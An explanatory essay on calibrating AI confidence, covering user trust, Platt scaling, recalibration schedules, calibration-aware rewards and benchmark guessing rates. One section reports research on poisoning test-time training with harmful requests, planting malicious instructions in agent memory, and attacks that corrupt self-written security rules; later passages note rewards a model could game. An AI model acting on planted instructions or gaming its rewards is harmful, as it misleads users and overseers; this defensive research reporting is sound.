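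AI systems can help users by expressing doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers.

Users also infer confidence from the style of an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A reflection loop that adds reasoning to an answer could make users more confident even if the model's stated confidence stays the same.

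### Hostile material inside the loop

A loop that learns from whatever it receives can also learn from material an attacker has planted. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, using five Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on competition mathematics problems with TTRL, which rewards majority answers. In some runs, they added 60 requests designed to elicit harmful content for every 100 mathematics problems.

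The extra requests reduced the models' gains in mathematics, even though the team trained them longer so that each model saw the problems as often as before. The last column covers three sets of hostile requests.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After training on mathematics only | After training on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% |
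| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% |

Some models began to reuse stock phrases. One often called a question a classic problem and answered 0, even when that was wrong.

Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training amplifies whatever a model already tends to do with the planted requests. Their results only partly support this. Across 15 combinations of model and request set, the share of harmful responses fell in 13, stayed at 1% in one and rose from 82% to 94% in another. But in one of the 13, the model had mostly complied at first, and the share still fell from 74% to zero. The team's explanation for the strong shift towards refusal may also account for this case. Their program treated the last word of each response as its answer. Refusals tend to end in the same words, while harmful responses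 end in many different ways, so refusals can win the vote even when they are a minority.

Adding 50 ordinary, harmless instructions to the mathematics problems also raised the share of harmful responses in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points. A purpose-built attack raised the share from about 1% to 45% in Llama-3-8B, but other versions of the attack had little or no lasting effect. A simple filter stopped the ordinary contamination in the case the team presents but failed against the purpose-built attack.

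An agent can also carry planted material from one task to the next in the notes it keeps as memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tracked malicious instructions through 155 long tasks, each spread over several sessions. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though the effect on the agent's later behavior varied widely.

The system under attack can write the harmful note itself. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that writes its own security rules. After observing a real attack, the defence creates and stores a rule that keeps blocking that attack but also causes a lasting loss of service. The problem can also arise without an attacker. *Zombie Agents* (2026) cites work by Shao and colleagues on agents that drift into harmful behaviour simply by continuing to adapt.

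A lesson can be true where the agent learned it and harmful elsewhere, and the attack in *OEP* (2026) targets this weakness. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that doing better on the current task is an unreliable reason to store a lesson, because the lesson may be an unsafe shortcut or apply too broadly. Its method holds each lesson in a temporary state, where an outside check determines whether to store, refine or reject it.

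These experiments show changes in behavior and accuracy. Khattar and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so it is still conjecture that planted falsehoods also make a model more confident. This is plausible, because an agent that rereads a false note and writes new notes agreeing with it would be counting the same evidence again. A researcher could test this by tracking the agent's confidence in one planted claim across sessions. It is also unclear how far the training results apply to frontier systems, or to attackers who control much less of the data.

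### Correcting confidence with known answers

The most direct repair is to compare a model's confidence with its results on questions whose answers are known. One common method, Platt scaling, converts the stated probability $p$ to log-odds and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a s+b)}}, \qquad s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ so that the corrected probabilities $p'$ best fit the known results. In the patch example, $a=1$ and $b=-3.06$ turn 92% into 35%. Asking a reviewer to look for bugs, or presenting an answer as the user's, can also lower a model's confidence, but the developer needs known results to determine how far it should fall.

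When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The 0.01 figure may be optimistic for new tasks, because there were only 100 patches. Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work is simpler, but it reduced the ECE only to 0.32.

But as long as $a$ is positive, the formula keeps the patches in the same order, so the corrected estimates rank them no better than before and the AUROC stays at 0.58. The company in the example would now see 35% on every patch and review them all, which cuts its cost per patch from 6.5 to 1 but saves no reviews. To save reviews, it needs a model that can distinguish good patches from bad ones. If the model could pick out 21 patches of which 20 worked, accepting them unreviewed would cost 10 instead of 21.

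For the same reason, recalibration couldn't remove the extra mistakes that the small Qwen model made in its most confident answers after training on its own output.

### When to recalibrate

A correction to a model's confidence can stop working as the model keeps revising its answers. Huang's *Beyond Accuracy* compares calibrating once before several rounds of self-improvement, once after them, and after every round. Llama-2-7B-chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered MMLU questions, then revised their answers using their own feedback. For calibration, the team trained a small network to predict a suitable temperature for each subject.

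Without calibration, expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise from round to round, and by the fifth round the models' high-confidence answers were less accurate than in the first. The paper's abstract favors calibrating after every round, but its results and conclusion favor calibrating once at the end, which gave a much lower ECE than calibrating once at the start or after every round. For Llama, both of those other schedules left a higher ECE than self-improvement without any calibration.

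The detailed results are better evidence than the abstract, and they make sense because calibration fits the model's confidence at the time, which each new revision can change. Calibrating after every round did much worse, which is harder to explain because that schedule also ends with a calibration. The team suggests that alternating revision and calibration dilutes the effect. The experiment supports checking calibration on the final version, but it used only two small models, both well behind current systems, so it can't settle which schedule is best.

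Calibrating first may also improve accuracy. When the team calibrated the DeepSeek model before the first round, its accuracy rose steadily, without the initial drop it had otherwise shown. Changing the temperature can't have caused this by itself, so any real gain must have come from the feedback and revisions that followed.

### A reward for honest confidence

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. They usually give reasoning models a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets the same reward as "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than no answer.

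Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduce a method called RLCR that adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for one answer. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

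$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big] = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q=p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. It then earns $p^2$ on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer to make its confidence more accurate.

For example, a guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. A model that guesses and reports 100% confidence scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, an average of −0.5. It would average 0.06 if it reported 25% instead. An answer with a 95% chance of being right averages 0.90 if the model reports 95%.

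Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, favors honest probabilities, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score here, a model whose best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right would get a higher reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong.

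Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other questions | ECE on other questions |
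|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the model was wrong 37% of the time. Its ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 were what it would get by claiming certainty every time. RLCR improved the model's overall level of confidence and also its ranking of answers, which rescaling can't improve. In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

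Most of the benefit came from the reward. The RLCR model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without that analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When the model trained on correctness alone was asked to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Better-calibrated confidence can also improve voting. Althoubi found no clear gain from weighting votes by confidence, but Damani and colleagues got higher accuracy than a plain majority vote when they weighted the RLCR model's votes by its stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR's reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

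The method needs an answer key to supply $y$. If a developer took $y$ from the model's majority vote instead, the same formula would reward the model for reporting its chance of matching the vote. The model could then be perfectly calibrated about whether its answers match the vote and still be badly overconfident that they are correct.

### Learning from wrong attempts

STaR, a simpler training method, keeps only a model's right answers and trains the model to imitate them, so it never learns what its failures look like. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) also uses the failures. The model attempts each problem several times, and its attempts are checked against an answer key. It is then trained to imitate the right attempts and to judge all of them, right or wrong, by answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether the solution is correct. The process runs for three rounds, and the probability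 of "yes" serves as the model's confidence.

On competition mathematics, the ECE of Llama-3-3B fell from 0.376 to 0.108, while STaR left it at 0.382. But the model solved only 8.6% of the problems, so most of its self-assessment examples had the answer "no", and it could improve its ECE just by answering "no" more often. Its AUROC barely changed, from 0.555 to 0.568, and its Brier score of 0.097 was worse than the 0.078 it would have gotten by reporting 8.6% confidence every time.

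The results for Qwen-3-8B are better evidence, because it solved about half the problems. Its AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.797 and its ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.131, while accuracy rose from 45.9% to 49.8%. The team tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. They warn that users may rely too much on a model that reports high confidence, but they did not test how people use its confidence scores.

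### Corrections that fail on new questions

A correction that works on one kind of question can fail on another. Suppose the company applies its formula, which turns 92% into 35%, to easy patches for which the model's 92% was accurate. The formula will still return 35%, and the company will review patches it could safely have accepted.

Yeom and colleagues saw a similar failure when they tested the models trained on competition mathematics on GSM8K, a set of much easier school problems. Training improved ECE for three of the six models and worsened it for the other three. For Qwen-3-8B, ECE rose from 0.215 to 0.364, although the model ranked its answers better than before. The model was right 89% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.11 of the 0.364, and the rest must be underconfidence. Training on problems it failed half the time had probably made it underconfident on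 problems it could usually solve.

A separate model that judges answers may also fail on new questions. Damani and colleagues trained one Qwen model on correctness alone and a second to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The second model's ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA but 0.24 on the other sets of questions. RLCR did slightly better on those sets, at 0.21, but that is still a large error. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. A version that first imitated written examples of uncertainty analysis reached an ECE of 0.18 after mathematics training, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, against 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. Developers therefore have to test calibration on the questions their users ask, and retest it when those questions change.

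### How often leading models still guess

Overconfidence remains common in the newest systems, though its extent varies greatly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent firm, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. It has 3,000 questions without answer options, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

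$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partly right answers}+\text{unanswered questions}}$$

In autumn 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate measures whether a model answers, regardless of its stated confidence, so a guess it labels 20% likely still counts against the model.

Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for the Gemini models.

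The most accurate model is not always the safest to rely on. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, the highest accuracy on the firm's autumn list. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong and guessed on roughly two thirds of the questions it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it couldn't answer and had a net score of 54, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

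Suppose a user accepts every answer, a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10, and a question without a full answer counts as a loss of 1 because someone has to look it up. Per 100 questions, the total loss would be about 230 for Claude Fable 5.1 and about 85 for Gemini 4 Carbon. If a wrong answer counted as a loss of only 1, Claude would have the lower total, with 32 compared to Gemini's 41.
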